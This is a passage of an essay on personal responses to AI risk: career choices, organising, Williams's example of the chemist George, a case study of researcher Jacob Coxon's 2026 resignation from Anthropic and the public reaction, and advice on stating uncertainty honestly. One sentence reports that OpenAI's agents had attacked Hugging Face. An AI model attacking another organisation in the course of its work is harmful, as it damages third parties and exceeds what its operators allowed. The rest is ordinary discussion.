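Someone who wants to change jobs to work on a risk needs an employer or a funder, but the work need not be technical. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Benjamin Todd proposes independent testing of the latest models, better legal protection for whistleblowers, and emergency plans that include an off-switch. A lawyer or a civil servant could work on most of these. Her contribution is the difference between what she does and what the next-best applicant would have done, and this difference is larger where few people apply. Someone who likes her current job can keep it and pay for somebody else to do the work.

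People who organise through a union, a professional association or a protest can make demands that an employer would ignore from one person. But organising succeeds only if others join, and organisers may spend months on a campaign that attracts nobody.

Of the possible responses, refusing depends most on what others do, because an employer can usually replace one engineer who walks out but not a thousand at once. But people also refuse for reasons that have little to do with results. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he declines, the job will go to a keener man who will do more harm. If only consequences count, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out George's integrity, because it treats his deepest commitments as one more item to trade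 off. George may therefore be right to decline, even though declining won't slow the development of the weapons.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that the post drew more than 125 million views.

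As a refusal, the resignation seems to have changed little. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists new models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had released by mid-November. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the company ended the day worth $1.3 trillion, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Coxon was outside Anthropic's headquarters with protesters who wanted a ban on AI that can build its own successors.

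The resignation achieved more as a public statement. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another senior Anthropic researcher, called the thread "very worth reading" in a post that LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reproduces. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) thinks journalists were far too ready to trust such people because they build the technology, but he too says the resignation sparked the debate.

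Ball finds this odd, since a junior researcher was repeating claims that others had made for years. He suggests that the posts may have been the final straw for a public that was already uneasy, as OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier. If many people were close to speaking out, one more departure could have prompted them to do it, as in the smoky room. In that case, somebody else might have prompted them a few weeks later without Coxon. Amodei called for a slowdown four days after the resignation, but he gave other reasons, so the timing doesn't show that Coxon influenced him.

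Coxon was probably easier to believe because of what he gave up by resigning. Anthropic employees receive no shares until they have stayed six months, and he left after four. But Hubinger and Marks were also heard when they backed him without resigning, though speaking second may have been easier. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI. In November he told an audience at Stanford that they were "blood money" and that he liked money. After people mocked him online, he promised to give all the proceeds to AI safety organisations. If OpenAI goes public as planned, that gift could eventually do more good than his resignation.

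Coxon would like to do safety research but told AFP there isn't enough time. He now calls AI "a political problem" and thinks only political action will slow the companies. AFP's reporter noticed that the attention had taken a toll on him, but Coxon said he felt "fine" and was more frightened by the state of the world than by the turbulence in his own life.

### Being honest about doubt

Coxon's most famous sentence was among his most alarming. He later told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, as International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared what pressure might do in future. His claim about what "the people building AI" believe also fits badly with his statement in the same thread that many at OpenAI had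 not deeply absorbed what was at stake.

None of this makes him dishonest. He wrote that AI "could" kill everyone, and he gave the qualifications when interviewers asked. But someone who read only the famous sentence would have a poor idea of what he had observed and what he was predicting.

People can also mislead by understating a danger. Coxon says that executives and senior researchers tone down the fears they express in private when they talk to the press. If so, the public is getting too low an estimate from the people who know most.

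Anyone who passes on a warning should give a rough probability and say what it depends on, what would change it, and which parts they have taken on trust. A tenant living below the dam might tell her neighbours that the engineer expects it to fail this winter unless the operator lowers the water. She could add that she has read the report but can't check the calculations, that she guesses the risk is between 20% and 80%, and that she would worry much less if next week's survey found the crack had stopped growing. If the survey brings good news, she can pass that on too, and her neighbours will have little reason to ignore her next warning.
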